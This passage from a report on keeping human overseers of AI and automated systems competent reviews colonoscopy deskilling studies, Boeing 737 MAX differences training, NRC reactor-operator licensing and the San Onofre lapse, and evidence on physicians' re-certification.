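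*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, who regularly used AI, performed without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After statistical adjustment, exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection (odds ratio 0.69, where 1 would mean no association).

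This comparison cannot establish that AI caused the drop. Patients who came in the later months may have had fewer adenomas, or something else in the clinics may have changed, and there were no clinics without AI to check for such a trend. After the software arrived, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. That would have prevented doctors from saving their easy cases for the unaided group, but it could not make the later patients similar to the earlier ones. The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, reports that detection fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts, so one unusual clinic probably doesn't explain the drop.

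The study design also doesn't show what kind of change took place. The doctors may have become worse at recognising adenomas, or they may have kept the ability but searched less carefully because they were used to a box appearing around anything suspicious. The distinction matters to an employer, though not to the patient being examined, because more training might fix the first problem but would do little for the second.

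Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

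| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

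The Norwegian result is weaker evidence against deskilling than it appears. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is close to the Polish drop. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, the ones a less careful doctor might be most likely to miss.

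Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies can be reconciled if the effect is a temporary habit. It would show up in the Polish doctors, who were switching between aided and unaided work during the same months, and fade in the Norwegian doctors, who had given up the software by the final measurement. This is plausible, but a third study counts against it. Taishi Okumura and colleagues observed 53 endoscopists over three years in which some colonoscopies used AI and others did not. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors with high detection rates kept improving in their unaided examinations, while those with low rates showed no significant change. However, three years is long enough for ordinary learning to hide a modest loss.

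Trainees may even benefit from training with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with AI with those who had trained conventionally. The AI-trained group scored better on later quality measures, but the study included only six doctors.

Nobody has yet confirmed the Polish drop, but it remains an important warning. Employers can check for a similar drop before the dispute is settled. A hospital can compare its own doctors' aided and unaided results every few months if it keeps some of the work unaided.

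### Differences training and the Boeing 737 MAX

Even an overseer who forgets nothing can lose competence when the system changes. Aviation handles this with differences training. To fly a large airliner, a pilot needs a type rating, which is a licence entry for that type of aircraft. Manufacturers often build several variants of one type, and a pilot who moves to a new variant trains only on the differences.

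In the United States, a board of specialists at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) compares variants of an aircraft and sets the minimum training at one of five levels.

| Level | Typical method |
|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or handout |
| B | Slides or a computer course |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces particular systems |
| D | Practice on a device that can reproduce flight manoeuvres |
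| E | Practice in a full flight simulator or the aircraft |

The level of training should match what the change demands of the pilot. A page of text is enough if a switch has moved, but pilots need to have practised their response if the aircraft can do something new that they must counter within seconds.

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. This affected how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing wanted the FAA to require no more than Level B training, so that airlines could move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator sessions. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required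 a simulator. The FAA board chose Level B, and many pilots qualified through a short tablet course that did not mention MCAS.

During development, Boeing extended MCAS to work at low speeds and gave it more control over the tail. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about this change. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

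On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. Boeing responded with a bulletin that pointed pilots to an existing emergency procedure, which amounted to training at Level A. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same fault. They cut the electrical power to the tail controls, as the procedure required, but could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. After the power was restored, MCAS pushed the nose down once more and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

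Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and react within about four seconds, but the real crews faced several alarms at once. Four years before the first crash, Casner and colleagues had reported that experienced pilots struggled with a very similar task, making sense of contradictory instruments.

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. By then Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors. Every pilot, including those who had flown the MAX before the grounding, had to complete simulator training before flying it.

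Better training might have saved one or both flights, but the main fault was a design that gave a single faulty sensor so much control over an aircraft. A simulator session in 2017 probably would not have helped either, since the FAA board could not require practice with a function whose scope it did not know. Differences training depends on an accurate account of the differences, and that account came from the company that stood to lose money if the changes sounded serious.

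### Training for an AI model that keeps changing

An AI overseer can face this problem several times a year. Suppose a hospital trains its overseers once a year and the maker of the haemorrhage tool releases a material update every three months. At best, an overseer trains on the day of a release and stays up to date for three months, or a quarter of the year. If the course is scheduled without regard to releases, the next update arrives six weeks later on average, and she is up to date for only an eighth of the year.

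These figures assume that each update makes some of the old training wrong, but many updates will not. A new colour scheme, for example, does not matter much. Holt needs to know whether the tool now makes different mistakes, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. If the old and new versions each missed 10 of the same 200 known bleeds, the maker could truthfully announce that sensitivity was unchanged at 95%. But if only two of the missed bleeds were the same, the old version would have caught the other eight that the new version missed, and Holt would have no experience of those misses.

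A hospital can check how an update has changed the tool's errors without relying on the maker's description. It can run both versions on stored scans whose correct answers it knows and look at the cases where they disagree. Airlines have no test this cheap for a new aircraft. The results could then determine the depth of training, much as in aviation. If the errors had barely changed, a note to the overseers would be enough. If the tool had started to miss a new kind of bleed, they would need to practise on examples of it. The comparison will not reveal problems that only arise with scans outside the stored set, such as errors on images from a scanner the hospital bought last month.

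The timing of training also differs from aviation, where pilots train on a new variant before flying it. A hospital could do the same by keeping the old version in use until its overseers had trained on the new one, but only if the supplier allows it. If the supplier updates the model on its own servers without notice, the hospital may first learn of the change by noticing errors.

### What should trigger a new test

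A rule can require overseers to prove their competence again on a set date, after a change to the system, or after signs of poor performance. The costs below are for a hypothetical hospital with 20 overseers, a half-day test for each, and four system updates a year.

| Trigger | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar: one test a year | 10 working days a year, known in advance | Anything that happens between tests |
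| Change: a test after every update | 40 working days a year, on the supplier's schedule | Slow forgetting while the system stays the same, and changes that nobody announces |
| Performance: a test after poor results | Few tests, but constant checking of past cases | Skills that the job seldom calls for |

The change trigger would take much less time if the hospital borrowed the idea of levels. If three of the four updates needed only a half-hour briefing and the fourth needed the full test, the total would fall from 40 working days to about 14. But the hospital would then share the provider's incentive to call an update minor, as Boeing's customers shared Boeing's.

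Performance triggers seem the most sensible of the three because they focus on people who are struggling, but they are weakened by the rarity of serious errors in a good system. Say that Holt reads 5,000 scans a year and the tool misses a bleed in one of every 500, which gives her ten chances a year to catch a miss. She catches 90% of them when fully competent, but only 70% after her skill fades. If the hospital retests anyone who overlooks three or more in a year, it has about a 62% chance of retesting her. It will also retest about 7% of overseers whose skill has not faded. These figures assume that somebody discovers every bleed that both Holt and the tool missed, which may take a second reader or a patient who returns in a worse state.

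Planted errors would give Holt more than ten chances a year to catch one. They would also serve as practice, and Tatel's results suggest that occasional tests slow the loss of accuracy. Separate evidence addresses whether formal re-certification exams make professionals better at their work.

The three triggers fail in different situations, so a hospital with a high-risk tool has good reason to use them together. It should base the calendar interval on the skill that overseers practise least, which for Holt is noticing when the tool has missed something. On any of the retention figures above, two years would be far too long for a skill that nobody practised between tests. An update or a run of poor results should bring the next test forward, but a run of good results should not postpone it, because an overseer's record can stay perfect for months if the tool makes no mistakes.

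## Licences that expire and licences that go inactive

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors in the US, licenses control-room staff individually under Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 55). The rules combine an expiry date and regular tests with a recency requirement. An operator who has done too little recent work may not operate the controls on her own, even with a valid licence, until she has worked under supervision. These rules have been in place in roughly their present form since 1987, and AI law has nothing as detailed.

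### How Part 55 works

eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, the federal government's online text of the rules, defines an operator as someone licensed to manipulate a reactor's controls, the mechanisms that directly affect its power level or reactivity (roughly, whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away). A senior operator may also direct other operators. To get either licence, an applicant must normally pass a written examination, an operating test and a medical examination. The applicant's employer must also show that it needs an operator.

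Under eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, an operator's licence expires six years after its date of issue. It ends sooner, without any official having to revoke it, if the operator leaves the company that runs the plant or the company decides that she no longer needs a licence. The licence covers only one facility, so an operator who moves to another company's plant must apply for a new one.

If an operator applies for renewal at least 30 days before her licence expires, it stays in force until the NRC decides, so a backlog at the regulator cannot stop her from working. The NRC considers her health, her training and test results, any violations or reprimands on her record, and whether the plant still needs her. Renewal requires no special examination. Most of the evidence comes from her employer, which certifies that she is healthy and has completed her training, and can also vouch that she has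 done the job competently and safely.

To keep a licence active at a power reactor, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of what a full-time worker works in a quarter. A shift counts only if the operator fills a post that requires a licence and is responsible for its duties, so watching a colleague does not count.

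If she falls short, she must complete at least 40 hours of shift work under the direction of an operator or senior operator, in the post to which she is returning. The 40 hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all required shift turnovers, when one crew hands the plant over to the next. A company representative must then certify that she has done this and that her qualifications are current and valid.

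Operators must also complete requalification, the NRC's name for recurring training and tests. Each plant has an NRC-approved programme that lasts at most 24 months and then starts again. Operators have to pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test of their skills at the controls. The standard programme lists 27 kinds of manipulation and plant event. Twelve of them, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, are covered every year, and the rest every two years. Operators can use a simulator to rehearse events that no plant would stage for practice, such as loss of coolant. The programme must also keep them informed of changes to the plant's design and procedures. If an operator does not pass, the NRC may require more training before she returns to duty.

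A physician must examine each licensed nuclear reactor operator every two years. If an operator develops a permanent condition that makes them unfit, the plant must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within 30 days of learning of the diagnosis.

By the end of a six-year licence, an operator has normally been through three training cycles, six operating tests, three medical examinations and 24 quarterly counts of her shifts. Expiry adds a review of her record and of the plant's need for her, but this review is the least frequent of the checks and so the slowest way to catch a loss of skill.

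### A missed quarter and the way back

Ellen Marsh, a hypothetical operator, holds a licence that was issued on 1 March 2023 and expires on 1 March 2029. In July 2026, after she has worked three 12-hour shifts in the control room that month, her plant lends her to a team rewriting its emergency procedures. She works no control room shifts in August or September. Because she needed five that quarter to keep her licence active, it becomes inactive on 1 October.

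Marsh is still in the requalification programme, so in November she takes her annual operating test on the simulator and handles a loss of coolant well. She is not yet allowed to take a control-room post, though. The test shows that she can deal with an accident, but she can't learn from a simulator that a pump has been running hot since Tuesday or that the night crew has started to log a certain reading by hand. She learns these things during the supervised hours, which is presumably why they must include a tour and the turnovers.

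At the end of November she works four 12-hour shifts alongside a colleague who holds an active licence. The plant's representative certifies her return, and on 1 December she takes the post herself. On a plain reading of the rules, the four supervised shifts do not count towards the fourth quarter's minimum because somebody else was responsible for the post, so she works five more shifts before New Year to keep her licence active in January.

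If the plant had instead made her move to the procedures team permanent, it would have had 30 days to notify the NRC under 10 CFR 50.74, *Notification of change in operator or senior operator status*. The same deadline applies when a plant terminates an operator or an operator becomes permanently ill or disabled. If the plant had also decided that she no longer needed a licence, the licence would have ended at once.

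Section 50.74 does not require a plant to report that a licence has gone inactive, so in October and November the NRC would have had no notice that Marsh could not work. Only Marsh herself, or someone checking the plant's own records, could have prevented her from taking a shift she had no right to take.

The quarterly count is easy to administer but crude. An operator could work five 12-hour shifts from 1 to 5 January and the next five from 26 to 30 June. She would meet the minimum in both quarters despite spending the 171 days in between away from the controls. European air traffic control would not allow this, because it limits continuous absence to 90 days. The return rule is also crude. Marsh, who missed the minimum by two shifts, needs the same 40 hours as a colleague who has spent four years in an office. The colleague will have kept up her requalification training, which helps, but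 40 hours is not long to catch up on four years of changes to a plant.

### San Onofre, October 2010

On 21–22 and 27 October 2010, a senior operator with an inactive licence supervised core alterations at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California. Unit 3 was shut down for refuelling, and the crew was moving fuel or other components inside the reactor vessel. The operator was also on a temporary medical hold, which barred him from licensed work.

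In *Response to Apparent Violation in Inspection Report No. 05000361/2011012 and 50000362/2011012*, Bauder (2011) explained the apparent violation to the NRC on behalf of the plant's owner, Southern California Edison. The plant's scheduling program held a table of requirements for licensed posts and displayed a warning if a scheduler entered someone whose qualifications were not valid. But nobody had filled in the specific requirements for the refuelling supervisor's post, so the program accepted the operator's name without a warning.

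The scheduling group should have caught the mistake anyway. A plant procedure required it to check an operator's qualifications before assigning him, but it did not. The procedure also required the operator to make sure he met the post's requirements. He was working at the time as a "work process supervisor", a job that required a senior operator's knowledge but not an active licence, and he assumed the refuelling post was similar.

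Part 55 also requires the company to certify that an inactive operator is fit to return, but the plant never issued the certificate. The rule works only if somebody notices that an inactive operator is about to resume licensed work, and in this case both the scheduler and the operator missed it.

On 27 October, other operations staff on the shift questioned the restrictions on his licence. The plant replaced him with someone with an active licence, and the control room supervisor suspended his qualification to work independently.

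| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Scheduling program | Failed: the post's requirements were missing |
| Scheduler's check | Failed: the scheduler did not make it |
| Operator's own check | Failed: he misunderstood what the post required |
| Company's return-to-duty certificate | Failed: nobody started the process |
| Colleagues on shift | Worked, six days after he first took the post |
| Power to remove him | Worked the same day |

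The four barriers the operator had to get past were less separate than they looked. A scheduler used to a program that warns about unqualified people will naturally take the absence of a warning as approval, though Bauder does not explain why the scheduler skipped the check. An operator who finds his name on the official schedule has some reason to think somebody has cleared him. One blank table could therefore have weakened all the checks that came after it. The colleagues had a different source of information, their own knowledge of the man and his restrictions, which is probably why they succeeded where the other barriers had failed.

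The plant's fixes were sensible but narrow. It coached the operator and the scheduler, told all licensed staff to read about the requirement, and added the missing criteria to the program, including medical restrictions. It also checked the staffing records for the previous refuelling of Unit 2 and the earlier part of the Unit 3 work, and found that everyone else in the post had held an active licence. Bauder does not mention changing how the program treats a blank table. A safer program would block scheduling for any licensed post whose requirements are missing, since the same failure could otherwise happen with the next new post.

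The NRC provisionally rated the violation at Severity Level III, on a scale where Level I is the most serious. Bauder reports no error in handling the fuel, and the operator may well have been able to do the job. But the plant let him supervise even though it had put him on a medical hold and so had a specific reason to doubt his fitness on those days.

### Reactors that should not need their operators

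Part 55 suits plants where an operator may have to act to prevent an accident, but some newer designs are supposed to shut down and cool themselves without human help. The NRC published the final version of a new set of rules, 10 CFR Part 53, on 30 March 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) describes Part 53 as one of two new options for future plants.

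Part 53 separates plants that need people to act in some accidents ("interaction-dependent-mitigation facilities") from those that don't ("self-reliant-mitigation facilities"). To qualify as self-reliant, a design must meet five criteria, which CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal regulations, gives in full. In essence, the plant must meet its safety limits without relying on any human action. Its safety features must work even if people make credible mistakes, such as switching the wrong thing off, and equipment failures must not make manual intervention necessary. The NRC decides whether a design qualifies when it licenses the plant.

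Operators at plants in the first class still hold individual six-year licences, but they no longer have to work a fixed number of shifts. Each plant writes its own proficiency programme, which the NRC approves. The programme includes the steps for an operator who has not practised recently.

Under Part 53, anyone whose job may involve manipulating the controls of a self-reliant plant receives a general licence without applying individually. The licence comes with the job, has no six-year term, and covers only the facility or facilities where the person works. According to the eCFR text, these rules replace the ordinary operator-licensing rules, including the medical examination every two years. Drug and alcohol testing and the wider fitness-for-duty rules still apply.

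eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* still requires each plant to give these operators an initial examination and a repeat one, with "an appropriate periodicity" for the repeat examination set in the plant's programme. The NRC must approve the programme before the plant uses it. If an operator fails or misses the repeat examination, the plant must take her off operating duties until she has completed any necessary training and passed a retake. Part 53 is stricter here than Part 55, which only permits the NRC to demand more training, but it is looser in letting the plant waive an examination if its approved programme allows it.

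| | Part 55 power reactor | Part 53 plant that relies on people | Part 53 self-reliant plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual term** | Six years | Six years | None |
| **Recent practice** | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Set in the plant's approved programme | Set in the plant's approved programme |
| **Repeat test** | Operating test every year, plus a written examination in each cycle of up to 24 months | Complete examination at least every 24 months | Interval set in the plant's approved programme |
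| **Medical examination** | Every two years | Every two years | None under the licensing rules |
| **Notice to the NRC when an operator leaves** | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | In a yearly list of names |

Under the change, much of an operator's standing depends on the plant's records rather than a personal licence. The general licence held by an operator at a self-reliant plant has no date on it, so an inspector can learn little from it about whether she is currently qualified. He has to check when she last passed the plant's test and whether she has kept up the practice its programme requires.

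The rules for existing plants may loosen as well. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules that would "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff", according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). In February the NRC had expected to publish its proposed changes to Part 55 in April, but by May the Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed the proposal for July and the final rule for 31 March 2027. Given those delays, the final rule may be late too. Part 55's shift counts and test intervals remain in force until it takes effect.

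### Should renewal depend on how much the human matters?

The main argument for relaxing these requirements is that the effort could improve safety more elsewhere. Operator requalification and NRC licence reviews both cost money, and if no accident at a plant requires a human response, a lapse there should do little harm. Part 55 already reflects a version of this reasoning. At research and other non-power reactors, operators need only four hours at the controls each quarter to keep a licence active, and six supervised hours to return after a lapse.

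A rough calculation shows how strong the argument can be. Let p be the chance, in a given year, that safety depends on an operator's action. Let f₀ be the chance that a well-practised operator gets it wrong, and f₁ the chance that an unpractised one does. The extra risk from letting her skill fade is then

p × (f₁ − f₀).

At one invented plant, an operator has to step in about once in 20 years, so p is 0.05. She is moderately out of practice, and her chance of failure has risen from 2% to 12%. The extra risk is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or one in 200, a year. At a second invented plant, the designers calculate that human action will matter once in 10,000 years. The operators there have hardly practised at all, and their chance of failure has risen from 2% to 80%. The extra risk is 0.0001 × 0.78, or about one in 13,000, a year. On these figures, a regulator should worry far more about the moderately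 out-of-practice operator at the first plant than about the operators at the second, who have hardly practised.

But the calculation depends on p, and at a self-reliant plant p comes from the same analysis the regulator relied on to relax the rules. If the designers have missed a way for the plant to fail, p is too low, and nobody will have rehearsed the event that exposes their mistake. In this example, p would have to be too low by a factor of 64 before the second plant's operators added as much risk as the first plant's. That is a wide margin, but an error that large would not be absurd for a new type of reactor with no operating history, and Boeing's analysis of MCAS had also seemed reassuring.

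The interventions a job rarely calls for are the hardest to keep in practice, as Casner and colleagues' pilots found with their faulty instruments. An operator at a self-reliant plant could go through a whole career without a real emergency, but she must still be able to judge emergency conditions and shut the reactor down. If an emergency does happen, she will have less experience to draw on than an operator at an older plant.

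The objection is right about training, but a regulator could still drop the personal licence at a self-reliant plant and insist on frequent drills for the few actions left to the operators. Simulator practice maintains a rarely used skill, while a six-year individual licence or a quota of quiet shifts does not. The drills would cost little because the list of actions is short. Part 53 permits this approach but doesn't guarantee it. The rule sets no maximum interval between tests at these plants, so their frequency depends largely on what the NRC accepts as "appropriate".

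The five criteria would be hard for most providers of AI to meet. To earn the lighter regime for the haemorrhage tool, its maker would have to show that patients stay safe if nobody checks the output, or if the person who checks it makes an ordinary mistake. The EU's AI Act starts from the opposite premise, since it requires human oversight of high-risk systems to reduce their risks. Utah's approach is closer to Part 53 when it relaxes physicians' review of AI prescriptions, but it accepts much weaker proof. A high rate of agreement between the AI and a physician shows that she seldom has to intervene, but not that a patient would be safe if she failed to intervene when she should have.

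### Controllers, pilots and mammography readers

Other industries combine expiry, practice and testing differently. The rules for European air traffic controllers are the closest to those for reactor operators. The rules for US airline pilots differ more, because a US pilot certificate has no expiry date and only the right to use it on airline flights lapses. To keep that right under the Federal Aviation Administration's airline rules (14 CFR Part 121), a pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in a suitable simulator, within the past 90 days. Captains also take regular proficiency checks.

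Doctors who read mammograms in the US work under federal quality rules (21 CFR 900.12) on top of their state medical licences. A reader must have interpreted at least 960 mammographic examinations in 24 months and earned 15 credits of continuing education in 36 months. Before she reads images from a new kind of mammography machine on her own, she needs eight hours of training in it. The clinic must follow up positive results and analyse each reader's outcomes every year, but the rules do not require readers to repeat a test.

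| Role | Validity | Recent practice | Repeat test | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European air traffic controller | Unit endorsement lasts up to three years | Minimum hours set by the unit's approved scheme; absence of no more than 90 days | Practical assessment in the last three months before the end date | After too long an absence, the steps in the unit's scheme; after expiry, the whole endorsement course |
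| US airline captain | Certificate has no end date, but the medical certificate lasts six or 12 months, depending on age | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Proficiency check every 12 months, with another check or a simulator course in between, unless the airline has an approved alternative | Three take-offs and landings under a check pilot, including a simulated engine failure on take-off |
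| US mammography reader | No separate federal term; state medical licence required | 960 examinations in 24 months | None, but a yearly audit of results | 240 examinations under direct supervision, or enough to reach 960, whichever is fewer |

The mammography rule has the best-designed process for requalifying. The number of examinations a reader must do under supervision grows with the shortfall, up to 240. A reader who has done 900 examinations in the past two years needs only 60 more, while one who has done none needs the full 240. Part 55 could take the same approach and require more of an operator who has been away for years than of one who missed two shifts.

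The pilots' route back has a different merit, which is that it includes a difficult exercise. A pilot who has not flown for four months has to handle a simulated engine failure on take-off, which is rare in service and dangerous to get wrong. A reactor operator could complete her 40 hours without a single alarm. She practises for emergencies in the requalification programme instead, which may be just as good, but an employer who copied the 40 hours without the rest of Part 55 would leave out that more demanding training.

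These minimums all count activity, which is an imperfect measure of the skill that matters. If five in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, a reader's 960 examinations over two years include about five cancers. She could miss two of them and still meet the minimum, which is why the yearly audit is important. The pilots' three landings have the same weakness, because they exercise manual flying but not fault diagnosis.

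This problem would be acute for a hospital that wrote a recency rule for Holt. The obvious rule would count every scan she reads with the tool, and she would pass easily, even though only about ten of those scans a year contain a bleed the tool missed. If the rule counted only scans the tool got wrong, whether in her regular work or planted in a test set, she might need extra practice every quarter to stay active. This rule would also credit her for tool errors she overlooked, so the hospital would still have to test whether she noticed them.

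## Whether periodic re-certification improves performance

The case for testing qualified people again every few years has four premises:

1. Competence declines after people qualify.
2. A test can detect the decline.
3. Someone then retrains or removes the people who have declined.
4. The benefit is worth the cost.

Evidence could refute any of these four claims. The first would be false for a particular job if people did it as well ten years after qualifying as in their first year. The second would be false if test scores were unrelated to results at work, and the third if people who failed carried on as before. The fourth would be false if people who never had to renew did just as well as similar people who had to, since renewal would then have no benefit to weigh against its cost.

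Research on skill decay supports the first premise for skills that people rarely use. For skills in daily use, the evidence is mixed. A research review by the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS, 2024), the umbrella body for the 24 boards that certify US specialists, cites many studies in which doctors' knowledge declined with time since training. In Okumura and colleagues' colonoscopy study, however, the doctors with the highest detection rates kept improving for three years. ABMS also notes that doctors' ratings of their own ability correlate poorly with outside assessments, and that most rate themselves too highly. A rule that lets people choose their own refresher courses would therefore tend to miss weaknesses they don't know they have.

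### Internists with and without an end date

Most of the evidence on renewal comes from American doctors. They need a state licence to practise, and many hospitals also ask for a separate certification from a specialist board. In 1990 the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) stopped issuing lifetime certificates and began issuing ones that doctors had to renew after ten years. Doctors who had certified earlier kept their lifetime certificates, which created a natural experiment because doctors who had entered the profession at almost the same time faced different rules.

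Gray and colleagues (2014), in *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement*, compared 956 general internists who certified in 1991, and so had to renew in 2001, with 974 who certified in 1989 and were exempt. Their patients were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The main outcome was the number of hospital admissions that better outpatient care might have prevented.

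| Per year | Had to renew: before | Had to renew: after | Exempt: before | Exempt: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventable admissions per 1,000 patients | 37.9 | 61.8 | 37.0 | 61.4 |
| Health care cost per patient | $5,157 | $7,633 | $5,133 | $7,793 |

Admissions rose equally in both groups. After statistical adjustment, the difference in growth was 0.1 per 1,000 patients (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.9). Costs grew by $167 less per patient (95% confidence interval $63.50 to $270.50) in the group that had to renew, a difference equal to 2.5% of the average cost.

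This is the best evidence available on the effect of a renewal rule, because the year of certification, not the doctor's choice, determined who had to renew. The interval for hospital admissions rules out a reduction of more than about 3%, so any benefit to these patients from fewer admissions was small. ABMS attributes the saving mostly to more efficient testing and patient management, which is plausible, but lower spending does not by itself mean better care.

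*Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification* (Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, 2014) compared 71 internists who held time-limited certificates with 34 who held lifetime ones. They worked at four medical centres for military veterans and together cared for 68,213 patients. The ten outcome measures included whether diabetic patients had their blood pressure under control and whether patients took aspirin after a heart attack. None differed significantly between the two groups.

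That null result is weaker evidence than it appears. One group had only 34 doctors, so some of the estimates are very imprecise. For the use of beta-blockers after a heart attack, the odds ratio was 1.0, but its confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 1.9, which is consistent with a large difference in either direction. The doctors with lifetime certificates had also all certified earlier. Hayes and colleagues adjusted for years since certification, but certificate type and seniority are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate.

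A later paper by Gray and colleagues, *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status* (2018), followed 1,260 internists from the 1991 group, of whom 786 had kept their certification for 20 years and 474 had not. Doctors who had kept it did slightly better on five of six measures. For example, 72.0% of their eligible patients had a mammogram every two years, compared with 67.8% for the others, and 58.4% of their diabetic patients had the recommended blood tests, compared with 54.4%.

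This time the doctors had sorted themselves into the two groups. A doctor who keeps track of her renewal deadlines may also keep track of which patients are due for a mammogram, with or without a renewal programme. The same objection applies to the many studies ABMS cites in which doctors who renewed were less likely to face disciplinary action.

ABIM charges for renewal and funded the 2018 study. Gray was on its staff by then (Healio, 2018). These ties are a reason for caution about the favourable results, though Gray also led the study that found no effect on admissions. ABMS's research foundation did not begin paying researchers outside the boards to evaluate renewal until 2024.

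Recent reviewers disagree about how to interpret this evidence. ABMS, which has an obvious interest in the answer, acknowledges that some studies found no association but says a growing literature supports renewal. Peri and Eisenberg (2025), in *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*, call the research limited and its results unclear, which is the more accurate view of the effect of the requirement itself.

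### What the scores predict

The second premise has stronger support. As an alternative to its ten-year exam, ABIM now offers an assessment in which doctors answer up to 30 online questions every three months and learn after each one whether they were right. They pass or fail every five years. ABIM (2025) describes a study of more than 4,000 hospital doctors who took this assessment and over 260,000 of their patients' hospital stays. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 stays.

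The patients were in hospital during the two years before their doctors joined the assessment, so the assessment cannot have improved their outcomes. The study does suggest that the questions identify doctors whose patients do worse. Almanac's *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance* (2026) summarises a July 2026 study of 7,089 internists, which similarly found that higher scorers ordered fewer services of little value to the patient.

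Neither study tracked whether individual doctors got worse over time, so a low score could mean that a doctor had forgotten a great deal or had never known the material. The difference may not matter to a regulator, but the argument for *repeating* a test depends on people changing between tests. If the same doctors always scored lowest, a single exam at the start would identify them with less testing.

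### What happens to people who fall short

The third premise is the weakest in American medicine. In one survey that ABMS describes, 82% of hospitals let doctors keep working there after their certificates expired, as did two-thirds of the hospitals that required doctors to take part in renewal. In a 2018 survey of 850 hospital staff who check doctors' credentials, 71% said their hospital required certification, but only 40% said it required participation in renewal.

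If expiry has no consequences at work, renewal can protect patients only through what doctors learn from it. Gray, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning*, surveyed 1,015 endocrinologists who were taking ABIM's quarterly questions. About 95% said they learned from the questions, and 54% said they had changed their patients' care or planned to. In the lowest-scoring quarter, 77% said feedback had prompted more study, compared with 60% in the top quarter. But the low scorers were no more likely than others to report changing how they treated patients. These results are all self-reported, and six of the seven authors work for ABIM.

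The UK relied less on exams and attached greater consequences to re-certification. Since 2012, its doctors have had to "revalidate", normally every five years, to keep their licences. They do this mainly through annual appraisals, in which they discuss evidence about their work with a colleague. Walshe (2018), reporting on research for the Department of Health, says revalidation is meant to assure the public that doctors are fit to practise and to improve their performance.

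The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors, commissioned a three-year evaluation from a group of universities. The resulting report, *Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation*, reports that most doctors now belong to a formal system of checks, which partly meets revalidation's first aim. It also reports that the GMC postponed decisions more often for women, younger doctors, and doctors from black and minority ethnic backgrounds, wherever they had trained.

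The evidence on the second aim is thin. Pulse reported that in the group's interim survey, 42% of doctors said they had changed their practice after their last appraisal, and fewer than half thought appraisal an effective way to improve care. MDDUS's *Revalidation “starting to have an impact” says GMC* (2016) notes that more than 26,000 doctors took part, only 16% of those invited. Those who answered may have had stronger views than those who did not. Revalidation also covers every licensed doctor, so the UK has no exempt comparison group like the Americans who certified in 1989.

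### Whether renewal pays for itself

Some doctors resent the time and money that renewal takes. A 2014 petition against changes to ABIM's programme drew nearly 23,000 signatures, and in a 2016 survey of more than 4,500 specialists that ABMS cites, only 14% said that renewal was worth their time and effort. *Medical specialty certification in the United States*, a paper critical of the boards, quotes an estimate that a general internist spends an average of $23,607 on renewal over ten years, with a wide 95% confidence interval of $5,380 to $66,383.

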